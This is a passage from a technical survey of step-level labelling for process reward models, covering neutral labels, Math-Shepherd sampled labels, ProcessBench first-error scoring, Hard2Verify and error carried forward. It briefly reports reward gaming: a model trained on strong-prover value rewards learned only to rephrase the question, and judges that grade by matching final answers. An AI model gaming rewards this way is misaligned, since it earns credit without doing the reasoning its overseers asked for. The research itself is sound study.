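Solution A scores 19 times as high as solution B under both rules, so the PRM selects A under both. But if a score below 0.5 counts as an error, the step error rate rises from 17% to 50%, and solution A, which has no mistakes, appears to have one.

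Real labels show a smaller but still substantial effect. *VisualPRM* (2025) introduced VisualProcessBench, a benchmark of problems with images, for which human experts labelled every step of each solution as positive, neutral or negative. The solutions came from four models of 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to the counts in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026), the benchmark has 26,950 steps, of which 16,585 are correct, 7,691 incorrect and 2,674 neutral. These counts give three possible error rates:

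| Treatment of neutral steps | Calculation | Step error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as correct | 7,691 / 26,950 | 28.5% |
| Leave them out | 7,691 / 24,276 | 31.7% |
| Count them as wrong | 10,365 / 26,950 | 38.5% |

The highest rate is almost ten percentage points above the lowest, although all the rates are based on the same expert labels. The gap is wider for the greatest common factor attempt because it has only three labelled steps, two neutral and one negative. Its step error rate is 33% if neutral counts as correct and 100% under the other two rules.

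The solution error rate can change even more, because a single wrong step makes the whole solution count as wrong. If neutral steps counted as wrong, every solution that opened with a neutral restatement of the goal would contain an "error", even if the rest was correct. When reporting errors, it makes sense to count neutral steps as correct and give their number separately.

### The middle label in later datasets

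In *ProcessBench*, Zheng and colleagues treat a step as either erroneous or not, with no neutral label. When they trained their own PRM on PRM800K, they counted both its positive (1) and neutral (0) labels as positive.

That conversion handles neutral steps but leaves a mismatch in the negative ones. PRM800K's negatives include true steps that are hard to check, which would not necessarily be errors in *ProcessBench*. The mismatch can't have been too damaging, because this PRM averaged 56.5 on *ProcessBench*, compared with 42.1 for the best of the other open PRMs tested.

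Recent work on training PRMs often uses only two labels as well. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), for example, uses 1 for a correct step and 0 for an incorrect one. A program that combined such data with PRM800K without converting the labels would treat PRM800K's neutral steps as errors, because PRM800K labels them 0.

*EduFlow* (2025), which covers school problems with images, has nine labels, none of them neutral. One is for correct steps, and the other eight are for different faults, such as misreading the problem or going off topic. A step is correct if it has none of these faults, so a harmless restatement would normally count as correct.

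Other schemes keep three labels but change what the middle one means. In *Unveiling Chain of Step Reasoning for Vision-Language Models with Fine-grained Rewards* (2025), a language model rates each step as Good, Neutral or Bad. Good steps make substantive progress, and Neutral steps are somewhat relevant but have minor flaws or gaps in reasoning. Counting Neutral steps as correct would therefore hide some errors in the paper's dataset, but not in PRM800K, where a step with a minor false statement is Bad under OpenAI's instructions. A flawless restatement also has no obvious place in the paper's scheme, because it makes no progress and contains no flaw.

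*AgentProcessBench* (2026) uses the labels −1, 0 and +1 for steps taken by agents, which are models that act through tools such as search engines. A 0 means "neutral or exploratory". Agents often have to look for information before they know what will help, and this label avoids penalising a search that turns out to be unnecessary. A +1 step has to be factually correct and clearly advance the task. A sensible attempt that fails could therefore get 0 in *AgentProcessBench*, while the corresponding step in a PRM800K solution could be labelled Great.

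Methods that aim to make reasoning shorter are less tolerant of steps that add nothing. The judge model in *SCOPE-RL* (2026) sorts the steps of right-answer solutions into five classes: useful, mechanical, redundant, reversion and error. Only useful steps earn a reward, and the other four classes carry penalties of different sizes. The method also calculates

S = (number of useful steps) / (total number of steps).

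A solution with seven useful steps and three mechanical ones has S = 0.7 and no errors. The remaining 0.3 is the share of mechanical steps, not an error rate, even though training penalises those steps.

*ChainPrune* (2026) also classifies redundant steps separately from valid steps, faulty steps and failed attempts at reflection. In one example, a step repeats that x = 6 after 2x = 12 has been solved. OpenAI's labellers would have marked such a repetition Okay.

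*ATTNPO* (2026) labels steps as redundant, necessary or uncertain, using "uncertain" for steps that mix redundant and necessary content. A step that contains a false statement and makes no effective progress counts as redundant, and an extra check of a correct result usually does too. These labels can help shorten a solution, but they can't be used to calculate an error rate, because the redundant class contains both false and true steps. The name given to a true but useless step doesn't settle whether it should ever count as an error.

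MR-GSM8K uses the same three label names as PRM800K but defines them differently. Zeng and colleagues define positive and neutral steps together, as those from which the correct final answer can still be reached, and negative steps as those that depart from the path to it. They record only the first error, so the published labels don't distinguish positive steps from neutral ones. Their definitions also depend on what can still happen later in the solution instead of on whether a step is true and clear.

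## Labels estimated from the chance of a right final answer

A step can be good because it is correct or because it is promising, meaning that a solver who continues from it is likely to reach the right answer. The definitions in MR-GSM8K use the second sense, as does a widely used method of labelling steps without human graders.

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) states the first sense precisely: a step is wrong if its conclusion is false or doesn't follow from what came before. For the second sense, *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) uses a probability,

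q(t) = P(the final answer is correct | the problem and steps 1 to t),

which researchers call the value of the partial solution. Correctness depends only on what is written. Value also depends on who continues, so the same line can have a high value for one model and a low value for another.

### How Math-Shepherd labels a step

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To label a step, they do the following:

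1. Take a problem with a known answer and a model-written solution to it, and cut the solution off after the step.
2. Have a second model, the completer, finish the solution N times from that point.
3. Compare the N final answers with the known one.
4. Under hard estimation, label the step 1 if at least one answer is right and 0 if none is. Under soft estimation, label it with the share of answers that are right.

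They sampled N = 8 completions per step and labelled about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems. A ten-step solution needs 80 completions, which takes a lot of computation but still costs much less than paying people to read the solution.

The greatest common factor attempt shows what the labels look like. The correct answer is 40,000, and the mistake is in step 2. The numbers of successful completions below are invented.

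| Solution cut off after | Is the step true? | Completions that reach 40,000 | Hard label | Soft label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 (factor both numbers) | Yes | 6 of 8 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Step 2 (200,000 = 2⁹·5⁴) | No | 2 of 8 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Step 13 (take the lowest power of each common prime) | Yes | 1 of 8 | 1 | 0.125 |
| Step 14 (the lowest powers are 9 and 4) | No | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

Two of the completions from step 2 factor 200,000 again and get it right, which is enough to give step 2 a hard label of 1. The first step labelled 0 is step 14, twelve steps after the real mistake. The soft label drops at step 2 but is even lower at step 13, which is a true statement about greatest common factors.

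### Where value and correctness differ

Step 2 is a false step from which the completer sometimes recovers. If it recovers with probability q, the chance that hard estimation accepts the step after N completions is 1 − (1 − q)^N. For q = 0.05, this is 19% with four completions, 34% with eight and 96% with 64. Extra sampling makes the hard label worse on such steps. Wang and colleagues saw signs of this when they labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand. Hard estimation with a 70-billion-parameter completer matched 86% of their labels at N = 4, but accuracy fell as N rose above four. They suspected that false positives caused the drop.

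A true step can also be labelled 0 because the completer is too weak to finish the solution from it. Suppose a solution to the same problem begins by writing out 20! as 2,432,902,008,176,640,000. A good completer can divide this by 200,000, find a remainder of 40,000 and conclude that, since 40,000 divides 200,000, it is the greatest common factor. A weaker one might get the long division wrong in all eight attempts. The same step would then be labelled 1 with the first completer and 0 with the second.

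On a very hard problem, every completion from every step may fail, so all the steps get 0, including an opening line that only restates the question. Even if the completer succeeds 5% of the time from a correct step, eight completions will all fail 66% of the time. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, lists inaccurate labels on early steps and a lack of useful feedback on difficult problems among the method's weaknesses.

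The method requires a known answer to compare against, so it can't be used for proofs or for many of the open-ended olympiad questions in *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark for models that check solutions step by step.

*SCAN* (2025) concludes that a PRM trained on these labels learns to estimate how likely the completer is to reach the right answer, rather than whether the step is correct.

### Sampled, model-judged and human labels

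Zheng and colleagues raised two objections to sampled labels when they tested PRMs on *ProcessBench*. The labels depend heavily on the model that completes the solutions, so they may not carry over to steps written by other models. Models also often reach right answers through faulty steps, so a successful completion is weak evidence that the preceding step was correct, especially on hard problems. The PRM released with Math-Shepherd scored 31.5 on the benchmark, far below the PRM that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K.

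Those two PRMs were built on different language models, which could account for some of the gap. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba (2025) removed this difference in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* by training the same 7-billion-parameter model on four sets of labels. Two sets came from sampling, one from a larger model that judged each step directly, and one from PRM800K. They tested each PRM on *ProcessBench* and on best-of-8 selection, in which the PRM picks one of eight solutions and the chosen solution is scored only on its final answer.

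| Source of labels | Training samples | *ProcessBench* score | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Sampling, new data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Model judge, same new data | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human annotators, PRM800K | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The second and third rows give the cleanest comparison because they use the same problems and solutions. Between these two, the judge's labels gave a score 6.4 points better. The human labels did better still with less than a third of the data, but they cover different solutions, so the size of that advantage is less certain.

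Sampled labels worked well on easy problems but poorly on harder ones. On GSM8K, the PRM trained on the new sampled labels scored 74.0, compared with 68.2 for human labels and 60.9 for the judge's. On Omni-MATH it scored 19.8, compared with 44.3 for human labels and 36.1 for the judge's. It also accepted only 41% of the error-free solutions to OlympiadBench problems. That could happen if many correct steps in its training data had been labelled 0 because the completer couldn't finish the problem. But sampled labels evidently don't always bias a PRM in the same direction, since the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels accepted 94% of the error-free solutions to the same problems and located only 7% of the errors.

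The *ProcessBench* score rises from 40.1 to 56.5 between the second and fourth rows of the table, while best-of-8 accuracy falls from 65.9% to 64.9%. The differences in accuracy are small, and none of the four PRMs beats a majority vote (66.2%). Wang and colleagues had earlier found that PRMs trained on their sampled labels were better at choosing answers to MATH problems than PRMs trained on PRM800K, though their dataset was four times as large and PRM800K's solutions came from a different kind of model.

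Zhang and colleagues say the reversal occurs because best-of-8 selection rewards a PRM for accepting a right answer with bad reasoning. They checked this on the *ProcessBench* solutions that have a right answer but a wrong step. On average, the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels found the wrong step in 3.8% of these solutions, and the one trained on PRM800K found it in 38.2%.

The two kinds of score also have to be combined differently. Multiplying the step scores, as Lightman and colleagues did, makes no sense if the scores are values. A solution whose value stays at 0.5 through three steps has a 50% chance of a right answer, not 0.5³ = 12.5%. The last value already accounts for the earlier steps. Zhang and colleagues found that using only the last score worked best for PRMs trained on sampled labels.

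### Choosing a threshold and filtering the labels

Under hard estimation, a step is labeled correct if at least one of eight completions from it reaches the right final answer. Zhang and colleagues tried stricter thresholds, up to 7/8, and results on both tests got worse as the threshold rose. This is surprising because one lucky recovery is enough for a false step to be labeled correct. A stricter threshold would reject more of these false steps, but it would also reject more correct steps from hard problems.

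*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, which studies problems with images, found that steps labeled correct because very few completions from them reached the right answer act in training like wrong steps mislabeled as correct. This doesn't contradict the threshold result. Leaving doubtful steps out may be better than giving them either label.

Zhang and colleagues filtered whole solutions in a similar way, keeping a solution only if sampling and the model judge agreed on where the first error was. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions passed the filter, and a PRM trained on them located errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. They then applied the filter to a larger set of three million solutions and kept half. The resulting 7-billion-parameter PRM scored 73.5 on *ProcessBench* and 67.6% on best-of-8, beating every other PRM in the table on both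 tests. Hard and soft labels performed about equally before filtering, but hard labels were clearly better afterwards.

### Measuring progress on purpose

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, reject the premise that a step label should record correctness. Their aim is to help a model find right answers, and they argue that a model may have to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps on the way. What matters for that purpose is whether a step improves the chance of success. They define its progress as

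A(t) = q(t) − q(t − 1),

the value after the step minus the value before it.

A step's value, the chance of a right final answer after it, partly reflects the work done before it. Suppose one step lowers that chance from 0.60 to 0.55, and a step in a different attempt raises it from 0.20 to 0.40. A search that keeps the step with the highest value keeps the first, even though that step made a right answer less likely. Progress, the change in value, is −0.05 for the first step and +0.20 for the second. Setlur and colleagues use progress together with value, because a search that used progress alone could abandon good attempts.

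They also measure progress with a separate model, which they call the prover, instead of the model being trained. A very weak prover fails after every step and a very strong one succeeds after every step, so neither can be used to distinguish good steps from bad. In one experiment, rewarding steps by their value under a strong prover produced a model that only rephrased the question. The strong prover could still solve the problem after a restatement, so restating kept earning a high reward.

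A simple way to build a stronger prover is to let the original model try K times and keep the best attempt. If one attempt succeeds with probability q, at least one of K succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^K. Take two possible steps, with q = 0.1 after the first and q = 0.3 after the second:

| Attempts (K) | Chance of success after the first step | Chance of success after the second step | Difference |
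|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| 32 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

The two steps are easiest to tell apart with four attempts (K = 4), which also worked best in most of the search experiments. With Gemma models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, searching step by step with these rewards was over 8% more accurate than ranking finished solutions with an outcome reward model. In reinforcement learning, the rewards raised accuracy by over 6% and made training five to six times as sample-efficient.

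This is a good argument for using progress in search and training. But the experiments compared progress with outcome rewards and with value, not with human labels of correctness, and they counted right final answers. They don't support using progress to measure how often a model reasons badly. With a capable prover, a true restatement makes no progress and a false step that is easy to repair loses very little, so the two could get nearly the same score.

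*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* gives a more practical reason to prefer value. During a search, a PRM has to assess a partial solution before anyone knows how it will continue. The paper treats the true value as hidden and the sampled completions as limited evidence about it. This accounts for the noise from using few samples, but even a perfectly estimated value would not measure correctness.

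### Correcting the labels in 2026

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared hard labels with the human labels in PRM800K's test set. With seven different Qwen models as completers, accuracy ranged from 61.0% to 66.5%, far below the 86% that Wang and colleagues found on GSM8K. Larger completers didn't help; the 32-billion-parameter model reached 63.1%, less than a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics.

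Their first correction deals with false steps that the completer repairs. A language model reads each successful completion and checks whether the completion explicitly revises the step. If it does, it counts as a failure for that step. In the greatest common factor example, both successes after step 2 would become failures, and the step would correctly get 0. Accuracy against the human labels rose for every completer, but only to between 66.7% and 71.0%.

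The second correction mainly targets true steps labelled 0. A failed completion doesn't show which step was at fault, so a judge can't repair these labels in the same way. Xie and colleagues instead trained a PRM on the labels, replaced any label that differed sharply from the PRM's prediction, and trained again.

| Training labels | *ProcessBench* score | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled, uncorrected | 30.4 | 71.5% |
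| Repaired steps relabelled | 44.3 | 74.7% |
| Repaired steps relabelled, then repeated retraining | 57.4 | 75.9% |

Both tests improve here, as they did with Zhang and colleagues' filtered data. Labels that more closely reflect whether steps are correct can evidently help a PRM choose answers as well as locate errors. The best-of-8 gain is less impressive compared with majority voting, which scored 75.8% on the same problems.

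*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey from August 2026, still reports that automatic step labels can perform worse than model judgments and human annotation. It cites Zhang and colleagues for this, so it adds no independent evidence.

Model judges can also accept flawed reasoning when the final answer is right. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) spoiled the reasoning in sound solutions without changing the answer, for example by deleting an essential step or shuffling the order. Recent frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, gave full marks to between 17% and 48% of the spoiled solutions. Many solved the problem themselves and then checked that the answers matched. In open models, replacing the internal representation of the right answer with that of a wrong one often reversed the verdict, so the answer directly influenced the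 judgment. PRMs failed in similar ways.

A judge's labels can therefore also depend on the final answer, even though the judge never samples a completion. Sun and colleagues asked for one grade per solution, and most of the flaws were gaps or misplaced steps rather than false statements, so their figures don't measure how often a judge would miss a plain error such as 200,000 = 2⁹·5⁴.

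## Marking only the first error

People who grade solutions by hand often stop at the first wrong step, as the labellers did in the second phase of PRM800K. In *ProcessBench*, by Zheng and colleagues, the whole task is to find that step.

A solution has n steps, s₀ to sₙ₋₁. The person or model checking it returns the first-error index i, which is the number of the earliest step with an error, or −1 if every step is correct. The greatest common factor attempt has a first-error index of 2 because step 2 factors 200,000 incorrectly.

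Researchers prompt a critic model for the index of the first wrong step. A PRM only scores steps, so they mark the first step that scores below a threshold. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses 0.5. For PRMs whose scores are not probabilities, Zheng and colleagues chose the threshold that worked best on the GSM8K part of the benchmark, and *The Weakest Link Tells It All* used the MATH part. The choice of threshold can change a PRM's score on the benchmark. Skywork-PRM-7B scored 22.9 on the OlympiadBench problems with the GSM8K threshold, and 27.1 with the best threshold for those problems.

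### Reasons for stopping there

Zheng and colleagues stop at the first error because it is debatable whether later steps are correct. Suppose a step finds x = 2 when x should be 3. The steps after it may follow the rules of algebra but use the wrong x. A grader could call them correct because the algebra is valid, or wrong because the results are false.

Many later steps don't have this problem. In the greatest common factor attempt, 11 of the 13 steps after the mistake don't use the false factorisation, so a grader can check them as usual. Only steps 14 and 15 are debatable, and a rule can settle those. *Hard2Verify* instructs annotators to mark a step as incorrect if it builds on a mistake. Other rules are possible, and the hard part is choosing one.

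Anyone who later needs a label for every step still has to decide how to label the steps after the first error. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) compares a PRM's scores with *ProcessBench* labels by treating every step before the marked error as correct and every step after it as incorrect. The paper concedes that this may not reflect how reasoning works. If the marked step also counts as incorrect, 14 of the 16 steps in the greatest common factor attempt are labeled incorrect, although 11 of those 14 are true.

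One reason Lightman and colleagues give for marking only the first error is that it takes almost no more work than judging whether the whole solution is correct. If no program can check the final answer, a person must read until they find a mistake or reach the end, so they already know where the first mistake is. Programs can check the answers to most MATH problems, but Lightman and colleagues expected such answers to be less common in more complex domains.

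They did not measure how much time annotators save by stopping at the first error, but figures from MR-GSM8K allow a rough estimate. Zeng and colleagues report that solutions to its ordinary problems average 7 steps, with the first error at step 3.4 on average. For the reversed problems, the averages are 11.3 steps and step 4.5. An annotator who stops at the first error can therefore skip about half or more of a flawed solution, but saves no time on a flawless one.

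Grading every step of a hard proof takes a long time. For *Hard2Verify*, annotators took an average of 90 minutes to grade a solution of about nine steps, and reviewing it took another 63 minutes. Some of that time must have gone into understanding the proof, which an annotator looking for the first error also has to do. A fair test would be to time the same annotators grading every step and marking only the first error.

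Stopping at the first error can also make the data less useful for testing whether a model can locate errors. In the second phase of PRM800K, the flawed solutions end at their first wrong step, so a model could locate every error by naming the last step. Zheng and colleagues therefore counted only 90 solutions in PRM800K's test set as usable for this kind of test.

Lightman and colleagues also wanted a fair comparison between outcome and process supervision. Both kinds of label carry the same information about a flawless solution. If a solution is flawed, the outcome label shows only that it contains a mistake, and the first-error index adds where the first mistake is. Labels on later steps would give process supervision a bigger advantage, because a flawed solution with 16 steps has 16 possible indices but 2¹⁶ − 1 = 65,535 possible patterns of correct and wrong steps.

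This is a good reason to stop at the first error in an experiment comparing the two kinds of training, but it doesn't justify discarding later labels when the aim is to count errors or train the best possible PRM.

### What the index leaves out

If step 9 of the greatest common factor attempt had also miscounted the multiples of 3, the index would still be 2. The miscount would not appear in the data, even though it is unrelated to the mistake in step 2.

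A simple model gives a rough idea of what share of mistakes is recorded when only the first is marked. Suppose a solution has nine steps and each has an independent 15% chance of containing a new mistake. The expected number of mistakes is 9 × 0.15 = 1.35. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.85⁹ ≈ 0.77, so marking only the first records an average of 0.77 mistakes per solution, or 57% of the total. Real mistakes are unlikely to be independent, so the true share could be quite different.

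*Hard2Verify* labels every step in its 200 solutions and marks 780 steps as wrong. Its published accuracy figures imply that 158 of the solutions are flawed, so a first-error index would keep 158 of the 780 wrong steps, or 20%. The other 622 include steps that build on an earlier mistake, but the labels don't distinguish these from new mistakes, so they don't show how many new mistakes the index would miss.

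The first error also tends to fall early in a solution. In the nine-step model, it has a 15% chance of falling in step 0 and a 4% chance (0.85⁸ × 0.15) of falling in step 8, although the two steps are equally likely to contain a mistake. Zheng and colleagues found that a large share of the first errors in *ProcessBench* fell in steps 0 to 3 for GSM8K and MATH, and in steps 1 to 5 for the harder problems, but this doesn't show that models reason worse near the beginning.

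The same bias affects training. If labels stop at the first error, a PRM never trains on labelled steps that follow a mistake. This may do little harm if the PRM only has to find the first error, but it prepares the PRM poorly for labelling every step.

A single disputed step can also change the whole label. In the flawed solution to x² + x = 0, OpenAI's instructions put the error in the last of the three steps, so the index is 2. A grader who notices the same missing root but thinks the division by x should already have dealt with x = 0 would return 1.

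The effect is larger if a solution has no other faults. Suppose one grader accepts all 16 steps of a solution and another objects only to step 1. The graders agree on 15 of the 16 steps, yet one returns −1 and the other returns 1. To handle such cases, Zheng and colleagues required three annotators to agree on the index and discarded the roughly 30% of solutions on which they didn't. They warn that this may have removed some of the hardest problems.

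### How *ProcessBench* scores a model

The *ProcessBench* score combines two accuracies:

- a is the share of flawed solutions for which the model names the exact step with the first error.
- b is the share of flawless solutions for which it returns −1.

The score, called F1, is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

On the Omni-MATH problems, OpenAI's o1-mini located 74.8% of the first errors and accepted 91.7% of the flawless solutions. Its score was 2 × 74.8 × 91.7 / (74.8 + 91.7) = 82.4, slightly below the ordinary average of 83.3.

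The arithmetic and harmonic means differ more when a model's accuracies on error-free and flawed solutions are far apart. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct accepted every error-free solution but located only 15.5% of the errors. The arithmetic mean would be 57.8, but the harmonic mean is 26.8. A model that always returns −1 has a harmonic mean of 0 because it locates no errors.

*Hard2Verify* calls the *ProcessBench* formula "balanced F1" to avoid confusion with the usual F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It also treats 50 as the score of random guessing, which is too high for this task. Suppose a model tosses a coin to decide whether a nine-step solution is flawed and, if so, picks a step at random. It accepts half of the flawless solutions but locates the first error in only 1 in 18 of the flawed ones, so its score is 10.

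A model gets no credit for rejecting a flawed solution if it names the wrong step. In *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) distinguish this failure from accepting a flawed solution and from rejecting a flawless one. In one of their examples, Qwen3-8B accepted a step that simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44 instead of x + 59.

Zhou and colleagues then changed the model's internal state to make it stricter, and it caught this error. When they applied the change to every solution, greater strictness tended to improve error detection but also made the model reject more correct reasoning. A score can therefore change because the model has become stricter, even if it understands the mathematics no better than before.

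### Asking for the index or for every label

*Hard2Verify* tests two prompts for getting a first-error index from a critic model. With one, the model gives the index directly. With the other, it answers yes or no for every step, and the first "no" gives the index. Both prompts tell the model to count a step as incorrect if it builds on an earlier error.

The table shows four of the 23 models tested. The counts of solutions are calculated from the published accuracies. Each cell gives the figure for the index prompt first, then the figure for the every-step prompt.

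| Model | Balanced F1 | Flawless solutions accepted (of 42) | First errors located (of 158) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 69.72 → 75.66 | 33 → 36 | 99 → 107 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.46 → 62.78 | 22 → 34 | 83 → 81 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 45.28 → 57.75 | 22 → 38 | 63 → 67 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 45.18 → 33.55 | 37 → 41 | 48 → 32 |

The paper suggests that labelling every step makes a model inspect each one more closely, which helps strong models and can hurt weak ones. GPT-5's results fit this explanation, since it located more errors and accepted more flawless solutions with the every-step prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results don't fit, because it located two fewer errors with that prompt, and its score rose by ten points only because it accepted 12 more flawless solutions.

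Most models became less strict with the every-step prompt, which explains more of the results. Of the 23 models, 19 accepted more flawless solutions and 13 located fewer errors. The change helped Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had been rejecting almost half of the flawless solutions, but hurt Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance that was already missing most of the errors. Balanced F1 rose for 12 models and fell for 11. With only 42 flawless solutions, a few changed verdicts can move a score by several points.

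With the every-step prompt, GPT-5 was also much worse at locating errors than at detecting them. It rejected 148 of the 158 flawed solutions but correctly identified the first wrong step in only 107. In the other 41, it first objected to a different step from the one the annotators had marked. Some of these were probably misreadings and others reasonable disagreements about where the error began, but the score counts them all as failures.

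*Hard2Verify* recommends trying both prompts with each model. Anyone publishing a first-error score should also state which prompt was used, because the choice can change how models rank. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores below o4-mini with the index prompt (52.46 against 57.62) but above it with the every-step prompt (62.78 against 53.35).

### Results from 2026

Papers from 2026 still compare new methods with old results on *ProcessBench*. *GPRM* (2026) includes o1-mini's 2024 average of 87.9. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which Zhang and colleagues released in 2025, has the best overall result, but the paper's own method did better on the MATH problems.

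*Hard2Verify* is much harder. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM scores 78.3 on *ProcessBench* but 37.3 on the same task in *Hard2Verify*. The 37.3 is less certain than it looks, because the published accuracies for this PRM are consistent with a test on 18 flawless and 82 flawed solutions, which is only half of the benchmark.

In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) left out *ProcessBench* because its solutions are much shorter than the reasoning they wanted to study. On *Hard2Verify*, they scored models on every step instead of the first error. GPT-5.4 reached a balanced F1 of 85.3 with the benchmark's original prompt, almost the same as the 85.8 reported for GPT-5. With their own prompt, which asks for a list of defects, GPT-5.4 scored 83.9 and Claude Opus 4.6, which missed more than a third of the wrong steps, scored 73.7.

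*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) also uses *Hard2Verify* to test whether a model can find all the wrong steps, reporting precision and recall.

Scores for labelling every step are not comparable with first-error scores. GPT-5 scores 85.8 for labelling every step, but 75.7 when the same labels are used to locate the first error. A model that misses the first error but flags the steps that build on it gets credit for those steps under the every-step score and none under the first-error score.

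## Errors a step makes itself and errors it inherits

Anyone who labels every step of a flawed solution needs a rule for steps that reason validly from a false result. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2024) leaves the correctness of logical steps after an incorrect one undefined. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) gives these steps their own label.

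A native error is a mistake in the step itself, such as a miscalculation or an invalid deduction. An inherited error is a false result reached by valid reasoning from an earlier mistake. Mukherjee and colleagues call this an accumulation error and define it a little more broadly, as any valid step with at least one incorrect premise.

In the greatest common factor attempt, step 2 is a native error because it wrongly factorises 200,000 as 2⁹·5⁴ and no earlier step is false. Steps 14 and 15 are inherited errors. Step 14 correctly picks the lower power from 2¹⁸, in the factorisation of 20!, and 2⁹, but the 2⁹ is the wrong value from step 2. Step 15 correctly multiplies 512 by 625, but it inherits the wrong exponent indirectly, through step 14.

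The number of native and inherited errors depends on where the steps begin and end. If the two equalities in step 2 were on separate lines, the first would contain a native error and the second an inherited one.

### Error carried forward

School examiners often penalise a mistake only once and give credit for later work that uses the wrong value correctly. This rule is called error carried forward, or follow-through. The International Baccalaureate's 2011 *Further mathematics paper 2 SL markscheme* allows follow-through marks if a student uses an incorrect answer from one part of a question correctly in a later part and shows the working.

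The rule makes sense if the marks are meant to show what a student can do. A student who factors 200,000 wrongly may still know how to find a greatest common factor from two factorisations, and steps 13 to 15 are evidence of that. Without follow-through, the student could lose most of the marks for one early slip.

The same markscheme limits the rule. Examiners may award fewer marks if the mistake makes the question much simpler, and they withhold marks if it leads to an inappropriate value, such as sin θ = 1.5. Step 15 contains an inappropriate value, because 320,000 is too large to be a factor of 200,000. An examiner could reasonably give credit for step 14 but not for step 15.

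SQA (2026), the Scottish exam board, also makes an exception for "Show that" questions, which give the result and ask for a derivation. Markers don't award the last mark as follow-through unless the detailed instructions allow it. If a student makes a mistake and still reaches the required result, there is a good chance they made another mistake.

Graders can also disagree about whether a mistake is small enough to carry forward. *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026) describes a solution with an incorrect substitution. Gemini 2.5 Flash treated it as a minor numerical error and gave 4 marks out of 5. The human marker gave 1, judging that the substitution invalidated both the field magnitude and the acceleration calculated from it.

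If a dataset used error carried forward, steps 14 and 15 would be labeled correct. The number of wrong steps would then equal the number of separate mistakes, which is useful for studying how often a model makes mistakes. The labels would be less suitable for training a PRM, because it would learn from an example in which "the greatest common factor is 320,000" is labeled correct.

### The strict rule in *Hard2Verify*

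*Hard2Verify* uses the opposite rule. Annotators mark a step wrong if it contains a mistake or if it derives from one. Their instructions give this example:

- Step 1 states that 1 + 1 = 3. It is incorrect.
- Step 2 adds 5 to the result and gets 8. It is also incorrect, although 3 + 5 is 8.

The benchmark's 80 problems come from olympiads and similar contests and became public in 2024 or later. Almost half are from the shortlists for the International Mathematical Olympiad. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote one solution per problem and divided it into steps. The researchers removed unsuitable solutions, including some with a few long, dense steps, which left 200 solutions with 1,860 steps in total. More than three quarters of these solutions are to open-ended problems.

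The 52 annotators could consult official solutions, and 35 of them had at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. Each solution went through three rounds of review after the initial grading.

*Hard2Verify* bases its rule on mathematical competitions, where a solution must be entirely correct to earn full points. This is a good reason to reject a proof with any mistake in it, but it doesn't settle how to label the steps after the mistake, because one wrong step makes the solution wrong however the others are labeled.

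A better reason is that a proof is supposed to establish each of its claims. If a lemma is false, a theorem that depends on it remains unproved, even if the deduction from the lemma is valid. A reader who wants to know which claims the argument establishes therefore needs the strict labels.

Strict grading can discredit a lot of good work over a small slip. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) found this problem in its own automatic grader, ProofGrader. A mislabelled point could lead ProofGrader to treat a long chain of later steps as unproven, although human graders would have given the solution high partial credit. It could also penalise one conceptual error twice and reduce a partly correct solution to 0 out of 7.

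A grader can trace an error without deducting marks each time it reappears. In the *RefGrader* (2025) workflow, the model first finds the errors and traces where the solution reuses each one, then awards partial credit based on how severe the errors are.

*AudioProcessBench* (2026), which covers reasoning about sound recordings, has a rule between the two extremes. A step that only restates or organises earlier claims can count as correct even if one of those claims is false, but a step that uses the false claim to advance the argument counts as wrong and takes the error type of the original mistake. If a model falsely claims to hear a dog bark and later chooses an answer because of it, annotators label the choice as an error about what is in the recording, not as bad reasoning. Under this rule, steps 14 and 15 would both be wrong and would take their error type from step 2.

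### Tracing errors through premises

To apply any of these rules except error carried forward, a grader has to know which later steps use the mistake. *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) defined a step's premises as the question, its context and all previous steps. By that definition, the false factorisation in step 2 is a premise of step 8, even though step 8 only counts the multiples of 5 up to 20.

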